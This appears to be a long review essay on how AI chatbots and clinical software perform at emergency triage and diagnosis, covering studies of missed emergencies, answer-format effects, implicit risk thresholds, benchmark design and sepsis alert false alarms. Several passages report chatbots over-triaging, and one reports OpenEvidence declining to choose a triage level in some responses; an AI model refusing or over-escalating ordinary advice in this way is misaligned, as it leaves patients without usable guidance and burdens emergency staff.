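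OpenAI made a similar complaint. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". A spokesperson also told Medical Economics that the company had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than physicians do, so real performance is unlikely to be better. A separate randomised study by Bean and colleagues, described in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, gives this some support. Language models gave accurate triage advice when they worked alone, but much less accurate advice when members of the public supplied the information. Some people left out details, and others misread the answers.

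Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection about format. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the 60 vignettes without the added details about race, reassurance or insurance. They also had a language model rewrite the vignettes in a patient's voice, and a physician checked that the facts and urgency had not changed. Two language models then sorted the free-text answers into the four levels.

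| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Explanation, letter and confidence score | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| Patient's voice | One letter | 20.8% | 84.4% |

The same case could therefore produce a miss rate of 21% or 50%, depending on the required answer format. Scorers classified every free-text "miss" as advice to seek care in 24 to 48 hours, though much of the advice was more urgent. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or no meter was available. About 60% of all free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient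 still had to check or report.

These results cast doubt on the 52% figure but don't show that ChatGPT Health triages emergencies reliably. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product itself, and changing the format may have altered the models' advice as well as how it was scored. One physician, who audited a sample of the answers for them, disagreed that the asthma patient needed an emergency department. Without the asthma vignettes, ChatGPT Health's miss rate would be five in 32, or 16%. But the original panel of three physicians based its label on asthma guidelines, and one physician's disagreement doesn't show that the label was wrong.

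Some of the same researchers looked inside three small open models to find where the format has its effect (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*). They trained simple classifiers to detect emergencies from each model's internal activity. While the models were processing the patient's description, the classifiers separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly (area under the curve 0.95 to 1.00). Just before the models answered, the figure fell to 0.87, 0.84 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance level.

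The evidence is too weak to conclude that the models "know" the answer and lose it when they have to pick a letter. The signal faded by about the same amount when the models were about to write free text, so the fading alone can't explain why the two formats gave different answers. Having to pick a letter also reduced accuracy in the smallest model but increased it in the other two. In the smallest model, altering the internal features most closely linked to the format changed at most two of 60 answers.

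### Recovering a model's hidden ratio

Neither the original test nor the reruns can show why a model chose a given level. A model that advises a patient to stay home may have rated an emergency unlikely, or it may have rated one fairly likely but the trip still not worthwhile. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, distinguished the two explanations by asking each model, in separate conversations, for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now and for a yes-or-no decision.

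Suppose a model gives five patients probabilities of 3%, 8%, 15%, 30% and 60%, and sends the last three to the emergency department. Its threshold lies between 8% and 15%. Under the two-action formula for a treatment threshold, the model is acting as if a missed emergency were about 6 to 11 times as bad as a needless visit, although it was given no such ratio. Real decisions are less consistent, so Yamin and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's decisions and took the ratio that best explained them. A single threshold for each model generally accounted for 80% to 100% of its decisions.

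They used the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study and tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek at three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 18 configurations. They included GPT-5-mini because it was reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health. The main analysis excluded cases in which the physicians would have accepted either an emergency visit or a doctor's appointment within 48 hours, leaving 576 cases, including 64 emergencies.

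All of the models ranked the patients well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 to 0.99 at high reasoning effort. However, the 64 emergencies were 16 versions each of four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes. A larger set of 1,248 cases counted the borderline cases as emergencies and added new emergencies, such as stroke, to cover about 20 emergency conditions. The area under the curve on that set was 0.88 to 0.94, which is still good and is the better guide to how the models would rank unfamiliar cases.

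The operating points differed much more than the rankings. ChatGPT Health's published answers caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to an emergency department. With no instructions about priorities, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Across the 18 configurations, the recovered ratios ranged from moderately to strongly weighted towards safety, and changing the reasoning effort shifted them. A hospital that changed its model or the reasoning effort would change how it weighs missed emergencies against false alarms without anyone deciding to.

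ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have caught at the same false-alarm rate. A badly chosen threshold therefore cannot explain all of the product's errors. It was also ranking some patients in the wrong order of risk, as physicians ordering heart tests did.

### What happens when the prompt states a ratio

Yamin and colleagues next told the models how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms. Each of the seven ratios they tried implies a probability above which the patient should go to the emergency department.

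| Missed emergency : needless visit | Send the patient if the probability is at least |
|---|---|
| 1:100 | 99% |
| 1:10 | 91% |
| 1:5 | 83% |
| 1:1 | 50% |
| 5:1 | 17% |
| 10:1 | 9% |
| 100:1 | 1% |

When the prompt stated a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in false alarms. On the larger set of cases, it caught roughly 30% more, with slightly more false alarms. Because false alarms rose so little, the instruction seems to have both lowered the threshold and made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probabilities. The prompt also asked the model to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, which may have helped as much as the ratio did.

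The GPT and DeepSeek models matched the ratio well when they reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. This shortfall could be a fault or a safeguard, depending on the instruction. A hospital that asks for 100:1 will get less caution than it wanted, but at 1:10 the same tendency keeps a model from fully treating a missed emergency as a tenth as bad as a wasted trip.

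A model can also follow the stated ratio exactly and still produce the wrong trade-off if it is poorly calibrated, as most of the models were. At 10:1, a model should send everyone with a risk above 9% to emergency care. If 30% of the patients it puts at 9% actually need that care, the cut-off is really 30%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2.3:1. Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians review a modest sample of local cases to find the cut-off on the model's own scale that produces the trade-off they want. This works as long as the model still ranks patients well and the link between its scores and outcomes doesn't change, so a hospital would have to repeat the exercise after every update.

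The study has other limits. Its cases are synthetic, and its yes-or-no question leaves out advice to see a doctor the same day. The version of ChatGPT Health in the original test is no longer available, and OpenAI has not published its instructions or safeguards, so the comparison with GPT-5-mini is indirect. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which has a competing health assistant, and a third did the research as an intern there. The researchers have published their code and the models' answers, so others can check the results.

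### Chatbots that err towards caution

Other systems make the opposite trade-off. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool that looks up medical literature to answer physicians' questions. It under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, and all these errors occurred in vignettes without objective findings. Reassurance from friends or relatives did not change its advice.

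OpenEvidence also over-triaged 68.0% of the home-care cases. Its caution doesn't seem to explain this, because ChatGPT Health over-triaged 64.8% of them while missing four times as many emergencies. Over-triaging a home-care case can also mean only suggesting a doctor's appointment, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people OpenEvidence would send to hospital. In 6.8% of all responses it declined to choose a level, always for low-urgency prompts without objective findings. A physician can then supply the missing findings, but a worried patient at home often can't.

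The clearest example of over-triage comes from psychiatry. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight companies on 112 invented cases, divided equally between four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In 763 of their 786 errors, they rated the case as too urgent. They correctly rated only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week, and usually rated these cases as more urgent.

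Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. They ranked the cases similarly by urgency and differed mainly in their cutoffs between triage levels, as Yamin and colleagues also found. Weilnhammer and colleagues then worked out a rule for each chatbot to correct its levels. The rules improved accuracy without increasing the number of missed emergencies, although the researchers tested them only on reworded versions of the same cases.

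The format of the answer mattered much less here than in the reruns of the ChatGPT Health vignettes. When the chatbots wrote a one-sentence recommendation instead of choosing a level, they still caught 96% of emergencies and over-triaged. This may be partly because the messages contained every relevant fact, so the chatbots had less need to make their advice conditional. The labels were uncertain, since two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time.

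Newer general-purpose models still miss emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test of three chatbots on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. The prompt asked for a clear answer to a patient and did not require a choice of triage level. Respiratory physicians judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Among the 50 questions that needed immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. When the researchers repeated every question about ten days later, the clinical advice was consistent for between 85% and 94% of questions.

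### Should the default favour safety?

Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system given no priorities either ask for them or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety. Their main argument is that a model without a stated ratio for weighing missed emergencies against false alarms still acts on a hidden one, as physicians with unstated thresholds do.

This is a strong argument for stating a ratio, but it doesn't show what the ratio should be. The case for caution rests on the difference in harm between the two errors and on the limits of what patients know and report. Patients who are falsely reassured may never learn that they should have worried, while a nurse or physician can correct a false alarm within hours. Patients also leave out information, and Thomas Schenk, a physician and chief medical officer at the care-management company Paradigm, told Healthcare Brew that models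 must account for this and "err on the side of caution".

The case against more cautious advice depends on how rare emergencies are. They made up 11% of the cases in Yamin and colleagues' main analysis, but they are probably far rarer among the questions people ask a chatbot. For every 1,000 people who ask, the table compares ChatGPT Health's operating point (48% of emergencies caught, 10% false alarms) with a more cautious one (95% caught, 20% false alarms).

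| Share of people with an emergency | Extra emergencies caught | Extra needless referrals | Needless referrals per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 52 | 89 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 4.7 | 99 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 100 | 213 |

The cautious setting looks favorable in the test, but if 1% of users have an emergency, it is worthwhile only for someone who considers a miss at least 21 times as bad as a needless visit. The table probably overstates the problem of needless visits, because many ordinary questions are about things like sore throats, and ChatGPT Health sent none of the home-care patients to an emergency department. A well-calibrated model would also give most users a very low probability of having an emergency, and would send few of them at any reasonable weighting of misses against needless visits. Since the models are not well calibrated, nobody can predict from these tests how many people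 a cautious default would send.

Even a low rate of false alarms could matter when so many people use ChatGPT. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of about 40 million daily users. OpenAI told Medical Economics that only a limited number of people had access to ChatGPT Health, so the 40 million probably includes everyone who asks ChatGPT about health. If one in 1,000 of them made a needless emergency visit each day, there would be 40,000 extra visits a day worldwide, compared with about 356,000 total visits a day in US departments. A triage nurse would put most of the extra patients at the back of the queue, which protects the sickest, but each would still take up a nurse's time and perhaps a treatment room. Xiao and colleagues add that a model that refers most people to emergency care may look safe but has little clinical value.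 Users may also stop believing a model that often sends them to emergency care needlessly.

Follow-up questions would ease this conflict. Asking whether an inhaler has helped, or telling someone with diabetes to check their ketones, is a test that does almost no harm, so its test threshold is very low. A cautious chatbot could therefore ask about danger signs even when an emergency is far too unlikely to justify a trip to hospital, and send only the people whose answers were worrying. Worst-first physicians use the history and examination in the same way. The case for caution is much stronger for questions than for referrals, but the main evaluations described here scored only a single reply.

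### Who should set the ratio?

Developers of consumer chatbots decide, intentionally or not, how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed emergency. They are badly placed to make this choice alone, because a missed emergency could bring them a lawsuit, while over-referral lengthens queues at hospitals that had no part in the decision. This might make developers too cautious, although it evidently didn't in ChatGPT Health's case.

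The ratio could instead come from physicians, but they disagree. In the conference survey of acceptable miss rates for chest pain, the answers implied ratios from 25:1 to 10,000:1. The 5:1 ratio that Yamin and colleagues describe as prioritising safety is much less cautious. A model that followed it exactly would not send a person with a 15% chance of needing emergency care to the emergency department. The comparison is imperfect, because the chest-pain clinicians were deciding when to stop investigating, whereas a chatbot can still send someone to a doctor the next day. But it suggests that a ratio chosen because it works well on a benchmark may be far from what emergency physicians would accept.

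Patients have the best claim to weigh a night in a waiting room against their own risk, and their circumstances differ. According to Digital Health Insights, about 70% of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital. Distance makes a needless trip more burdensome and a delay in seeking care more dangerous, so it doesn't clearly justify a higher or lower ratio. Patients may also ask for less caution for bad reasons, such as fear of the bill or a relative's assurance that nothing is wrong.

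For a tool inside a hospital, the clinicians who answer for its advice should choose the ratio at which it weighs missed emergencies against false alarms, based on local cases and how full the department is. A consumer chatbot serves people near thousands of hospitals, so a public body should take medical advice and set a minimum level of caution, and patients should be free to ask for more. Developers should publish the ratio they use and the miss and false-alarm rates it produces, so that others can check them, as researchers did with the 1.8% threshold for pulmonary embolism.

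## Testing AI on missed emergencies instead of correct diagnoses

Researchers can judge triage advice by whether it sends the right people to hospital. When they test AI as an aid to emergency physicians, they more often check whether it names the right diagnosis. A model can do well on that measure and still miss the dangerous conditions that worst-first physicians look for.

### The Boston experiment

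The best-known test of this kind, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley et al., *Science*, April 2026), compared OpenAI's o1 model with two internal medicine physicians on 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and the physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points: at triage, after the emergency physician's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

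Two other internal medicine physicians read each patient's full record and agreed on a final diagnosis. They then scored every list from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written it. Software had put all the lists into the same format. When the scorers tried to guess the source, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The table shows how often a list scored 4 or 5, meaning it contained the final diagnosis or something very close.

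| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The researchers found significant differences at the first two points but not at admission. At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients and the two physicians for 42 and 38. The scorers initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, which adds some uncertainty to these results. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), covers 79 patients and has slightly different triage figures (65.8% for o1 against 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians).

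Angelo's *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (2026), in Fortune, was typical of the coverage. Brodeur and colleagues were more careful, calling the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledging that emergency decisions often centre on triage, disposition and immediate management rather than diagnostic accuracy. Adam Rodman, a senior author, described the model as "a second set of eyes" in Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026). He thought its most obvious use was detecting when a doctor may be heading in the wrong direction.

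For that use, it matters most whether the model names a dangerous condition that the doctor has overlooked. At triage, o1's lists lacked the final diagnosis for 25 of the 76 patients, and the paper does not break these cases down by how dangerous the condition was. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield similarly complained in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that there was no analysis of where or for whom the model fails.

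### The measure of can't-miss diagnoses

Brodeur and colleagues did test how well the model named can't-miss diagnoses in another experiment, which got much less attention. They used 18 teaching cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* curriculum. For an earlier study, three internal medicine physicians had verified a list of can't-miss diagnoses for each case. The researchers gave o1-preview, an early version of o1, only the information available at triage and counted how many of the listed conditions it named.

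The median share for o1-preview was 0.92, and in a quarter of the cases it was 0.62 or lower. The model did not do significantly better than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents. With so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, so it doesn't show that the model and the physicians were equally safe. But o1-preview had a clear lead on other tests and did not have one on this measure, which is the closest to worst-first practice.

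One possible reason is that the other tests rewarded long answers. allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the model's lead was largest on a checklist that gave points for each correct item and deducted none for unnecessary tests. This matters less for the emergency department experiment, where nobody could list more than five diagnoses.

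### Panthagani's critique

Kristen Panthagani, a physician training in emergency medicine, responded to the headlines with *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, published in You Can Know Things. Panthagani called the result impressive but said it did not show that AI beat emergency physicians. NPR and TechCrunch later changed their headlines.

Her simplest objection is that nobody tested emergency physicians. The two internists trailed o1 at the stages that emergency physicians usually handle and did about as well as o1 at admission, which is internists' usual work. This fits her view that they lacked practice with sparse information. A simpler possible explanation is that the final diagnosis becomes easier to name as results arrive, which leaves o1 less room to outperform them. Two physicians are also too few to represent any specialty.

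Panthagani's main objection is that emergency physicians do not try to guess the final diagnosis. If they can name only five causes of chest pain, they will include a heart attack before heartburn. By design, their lists are often "wrong" about the final diagnosis, but they should not leave out an emergency. It is therefore hard to predict how emergency physicians would have scored, because their experience at triage should raise their scores but their worst-first habit should lower them, even if it makes their patients safer.

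She also notes that the study included only admitted patients, all of whom, according to the preprint, went to general medicine or medical intensive care. The sample therefore left out everyone sent home, including anyone sent home by mistake. It also left out patients admitted to other services, such as surgery, which often treats aortic dissections.

Her last objection is that the model worked from information the emergency team had gathered. It did not interview or examine anyone, choose tests or decide whom to see first. At the second point in care, it could read the emergency physician's reasoning, and at admission, the ward team's assessment and plan. The objection undermines the claim that AI performed emergency physicians' tasks, but not the comparison with the two internists, who read the same notes. At triage, where o1 had its widest lead, the notes were mostly a nurse's observations,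 although they included a presumptive diagnosis.

Panthagani proposes measuring how often a model misses deadly diagnoses. Addressing her objections about specialty and notes would require a different experiment, but this measure could change which system looks better on the same data.

### Two lists for the same chest pain

Suppose 1,000 patients with chest pain look alike at triage, so a physician would write the same five-item list of possible causes for each. One possible list contains the five most common causes, and another contains five dangerous ones. The numbers in this example are invented.

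| Final diagnosis | Patients | On the likeliest-first list | On the worst-first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained chest muscle | 350 | Yes | No |
| Acid reflux | 200 | Yes | No |
| Panic attack | 120 | Yes | No |
| Viral infection | 80 | Yes | No |
| Heart attack | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| Unstable angina | 40 | No | Yes |
| Pulmonary embolism | 15 | No | Yes |
| Aortic dissection | 3 | No | Yes |
| Tension pneumothorax | 2 | No | Yes |
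| Other harmless causes | 120 | No | No |

The likeliest-first list contains the final diagnosis for 820 patients, an accuracy of 82%, while the worst-first list contains it for only 130 (13%). Can't-miss coverage is the share of patients with a dangerous condition whose list names that condition. The worst-first list names it for all 130 of these patients, but the likeliest-first list names it only for the 70 with heart attacks, or 54%. A study that scored accuracy would therefore rank the likeliest-first list higher, even though it leaves out 60 emergencies.

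A mixed list can do well on both measures. A list of heart attack, unstable angina, pulmonary embolism, strained muscle and acid reflux has an accuracy of 67.5% and a coverage of 96%.

The results also depend on which patients are studied. If the hospital admitted all 130 emergencies and 20 other patients, and researchers studied only those 150, the worst-first list would be right for 87% of them and the likeliest-first list for at most 60%. Panthagani's point about "wrong" lists is therefore weaker for admitted patients than for a whole waiting room. It is hard to say how much weaker, because hospitals also admit many people with conditions on neither list, such as heart failure.

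Software that listed the same five dangerous conditions for every patient with chest pain would score 100% on coverage in this example. A useful test must therefore also count the investigations that a list would prompt.

### ER-Reason

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that follows patients through the emergency department, using 25,174 notes from 3,437 patients at a large academic hospital. Models assign a triage level, name the final diagnosis and choose a disposition, and the researchers compare each answer with the one in the record.

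A separate set of 194 cases tests belief updating, which means revising the estimated likelihood of a diagnosis as evidence arrives. The model starts with a brief description of the patient and a short list of possible diagnoses. It then receives one new fact at a time and rates, from −2 to +2, how much that fact changes the likelihood of one diagnosis. For example, a fast pulse should barely change the likelihood of pulmonary embolism, because fever and dehydration also cause a fast pulse. After each step, the model ranks the whole list again. Emergency physicians rated the same steps.

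Of the eight models tested, GPT-5.2 Thinking did best on diagnosis and disposition. It matched the recorded triage level for 62.5% of patients, the exact diagnosis code for 39.9% and the disposition for 71.5%. On belief updating, seven models had a weighted kappa of 0.65 to 0.69 against the physicians' ratings. Two physicians gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so a model can't be expected to agree with them perfectly. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in this test.

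When the researchers also showed GPT-5.2 Thinking the physicians' reasons for each rating, its top choice was correct in 88.1% of cases, up from 70.1%. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models are held back more by trouble weighing evidence than by a lack of medical knowledge. They acknowledge that the physicians' reasons may also have pointed to the most relevant diagnosis.

Mehandru and colleagues also scored the models on a combined measure of disposition and diagnosis. GPT-5.2 was right for 87.4% of patients who were urgent or admitted, but for only 37.0% of less urgent patients who went home. The researchers interpret this difference as over-triage and suggest that the models may be better suited to worst-first reasoning.

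That reading is doubtful for two reasons. The combined measure probably doesn't require the right diagnosis, since GPT-5.2 named even the right category for only 43% of all patients. A model could score well on the sicker group by admitting most people. The researchers also excluded patients whose urgency and disposition didn't match, including 434 whom nurses had rated as urgent but physicians sent home, and 35 whom nurses had rated as less urgent but physicians admitted. Those patients would best show whether a model's caution is well placed.

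### Tests that count dangerous misses

Two newer tests score dangerous conditions separately. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used records from emergency visits that ended in admission. The researchers gave models only what was in the record at admission and had them name the diagnoses that the emergency department later recorded. They scored six time-critical conditions separately: heart attack, sepsis, bleeding in the skull, pulmonary embolism, stroke and bleeding in the gut.

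| Who made the diagnosis | Recorded emergencies named | Named emergencies that were in the record |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 78% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 25–28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 25–28% |
| Small model trained on these records | 54% | 78% |

The small model had the best overall diagnostic score but missed almost half of the emergencies. Training on recorded diagnoses had taught it to name few conditions, which improves the overall score. Some of the false alarms in the last column occur because the test relies on those records. If a physician suspects an embolism and a scan rules it out, the suspicion was reasonable, but the record doesn't list an embolism, so the test counts the suspicion as an error.

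Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, gave models a chest-pain patient's triage record and history. Each model then ordered tests at set prices and decided when to stop and name a diagnosis. The researchers counted a seriously wrong answer as a dangerous miss if the patient had a heart attack, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection, pneumothorax or cardiac tamponade (fluid squeezing the heart).

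Among the ten models, Qwen3.8-27B had the highest diagnostic score and the lowest median cost, $105 per patient, but it missed 30.2% of the dangerous cases. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored slightly lower and spent $374, but it missed fewer of them, 24.5%. Some models ended the workup after a negative troponin test and never ordered the CT scan that could have shown an embolism or a dissection.

Wu and colleagues also tested four emergency physicians in China, who missed 33.6% of the dangerous cases and spent a median of $613. Their average diagnostic score was lower than most of the models' scores. Recruiting emergency physicians, as Panthagani wants, therefore doesn't guarantee a better human result. However, these four worked from machine-translated Boston records in unfamiliar software, and their individual miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%.

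### What a fitting measure needs

Researchers first need to agree on which conditions count as dangerous. The lists in these two tests share only heart attack and pulmonary embolism. Neither includes unstable angina, which is on Croskerry's list for chest pain. Wu and colleagues describe models labeling unstable angina as pain unrelated to the heart, but they don't count those errors in their dangerous-miss rate. Emergency physicians could set the list for each complaint before anyone sees the models' answers.

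Researchers should also weight misses by harm and count the tests a system prompts. Suppose a death has a harm score of 1, a missed dissection 0.3, a missed case of unstable angina 0.02 and an unnecessary test 0.002. System A misses two dissections, for a total of 0.6. System B misses ten cases of unstable angina, for a total of 0.2, so it does less harm despite missing five times as many emergencies. But if B also prompts 300 more unnecessary tests than A, its total rises to 0.8 and A is the better system. Both these weights and the choice to count every miss equally are open to dispute.

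Finally, the sample must include patients who went home. This group includes patients whose emergencies the department missed, for whom a second opinion could help most, and most of the healthy people whom an overcautious system would send for scans. Researchers would have to follow these patients for perhaps 30 days to find out what was wrong with them. ER-Reason includes discharged patients but uses the physician's decision as the correct answer, so a model that recognised an emergency the physician had missed would lose points.

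| Test | Separate score for dangerous conditions | Misses weighted by harm | Tests or false alarms counted | Discharged patients included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues' emergency cases | No | No | No | No |
| ER-Reason | No | No | No | Yes |
| EarlyDx | Six conditions | No | False alarms | No |
| Wu and colleagues' chest-pain test | Five conditions | No | Cost of tests | No |

### Why rare emergencies need large samples

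A miss rate depends only on the patients who have an emergency, and an ordinary sample includes few of them. If eight of the 76 Boston patients had a can't-miss condition, a system that misses 30% of emergencies would still have a 6% chance of catching all eight.

Comparing two systems takes far more patients. Suppose one misses a share p₁ of emergencies and the other a share p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs to see about

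n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

emergencies. If the miss rates are 10% and 5%, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025, or about 432. The number of patients needed to find 432 emergencies depends on how common emergencies are.

| Share of patients with an emergency | Patients needed per system |
|---|---|
| 35%, as in Wu and colleagues' sample of 400 | 1,200 |
| 7%, as in a sample of 200 from EarlyDx | 6,200 |
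| 1% | 43,200 |
| 0.3%, as for dissection in the chest-pain example | 144,000 |

Testing both systems on the same patients reduces the number of emergencies needed. In the best case, where the better system misses only patients whom the other also misses, about 155 emergencies are enough. If 1% of patients have an emergency, the test still needs 15,500 patients.

Showing that a system can safely send patients home also takes many cases. Nearly half of the clinicians in the 2018 conference survey would accept a miss rate of no more than 0.1% for chest pain. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets that limit, researchers would need to see it clear about 3,000 patients without a miss.

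Researchers can save effort by including more emergencies in the test set, as Wu and colleagues did by choosing 139 time-critical cases among their 400. This gives a better estimate of the miss rate but makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in a real department, so researchers also need a sample of ordinary patients. Even 139 emergencies are too few for close comparisons. The gap between Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was eight patients, which could easily be due to chance.

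Old records can supply many more cases. Wu and colleagues' full set of 9,302 visits includes about 1,500 time-critical ones. A model can work through all of them but physicians can't, so the human comparison is likely to remain the least certain part of such tests. For conditions as rare as dissection, researchers would also have to pool records from many hospitals.

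## Automated alerts: what happens when every patient is screened

Because emergencies are rare, an AI system is hard to test and can also burden staff with false alarms. An alert system scores every patient, including those with sprained ankles. If its developers set the cut-off as cautiously as a worst-first physician would, most of its alarms will be false, even if it ranks patients accurately by risk.

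### Why most alarms are false

Suppose software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 emergency patients, ten of whom (1%) have the condition it looks for. It would flag nine of those ten patients and 99 of the other 990, so nine of the 108 alarms that staff receive would be true.

If a more cautious cut-off raises the sensitivity to 99% and lowers the specificity to 50%, the software flags nearly all ten patients but also 495 others. It catches about one more patient but raises 396 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if missing a patient is at least 440 times as bad as a false alarm.

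Hospitals also want to screen for more than one condition. Suppose a hospital runs ten such detectors, each for a different condition, and their errors are independent. A patient with none of the conditions has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of causing no alarm, so 65% of these patients get at least one false alarm. To reduce that share to 10%, each detector would need a specificity of about 99%.

Real detectors are not independent, because they use the same patient data. A fast pulse can raise the scores for sepsis, pulmonary embolism and internal bleeding all at once. The total number of false alarms stays the same, but they affect fewer patients.

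### How a physician keeps the list short

Worst-first physicians avoid this problem by checking only a short list of diagnoses that fit the complaint, then dropping some as evidence arrives. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of this approach on the same detector.

| Patients the detector checks | With the condition | Without it | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
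| Everyone | 10 | 990 | 9 | 99 |
| Those whose complaint fits | 10 | 190 | 9 | 19 |
| Those still in doubt after the history and examination | 10 | 90 | 9 | 9 |

The share of alarms that are true rises from 8% to 32% and then to 50% with the same detector. The physician has raised the pretest probability by using information that takes little effort to get and often isn't in the record when the software runs.

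The table assumes that the physician misses none of the ten patients. In practice, a patient whose aortic dissection resembles constipation would never reach the second row. The studies of heart tests and lung scans also found that physicians give too little weight to risks in a patient's history. The best reason to screen everyone is to catch these patients. Limiting an alert to people with a complaint that fits the disease removes most of the false alarms, but it also excludes the patients whom physicians are most likely to overlook.

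### The record of sepsis alerts

Sepsis looks like a good target for software that screens every patient. It can follow almost any infection, and its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many harmless causes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

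The best-known sepsis alert comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. It released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The software gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. A 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The area under the ROC curve was only 0.63. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

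Judging from these figures, about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis, and clinicians were already treating many of those who did. Only 183 flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis that clinicians had not treated in time. Epic had reported much better results. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise.

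In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The second version did better at all four, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. The paper cites several studies that found the first version performed poorly, including *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which tested it in two county emergency departments.

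For each system, the researchers chose a cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis patients before the sepsis began. The table shows how many false alarms each cut-off caused.

| Health system | Cut-off score | Patients without sepsis who were flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% | 35 |
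| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% | 21 |

A score of 20 would cause an alert at Michigan but not at the other three, so a hospital can't safely copy another's cut-off. The 60% sensitivity is also an overestimate for patients who arrive very ill. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

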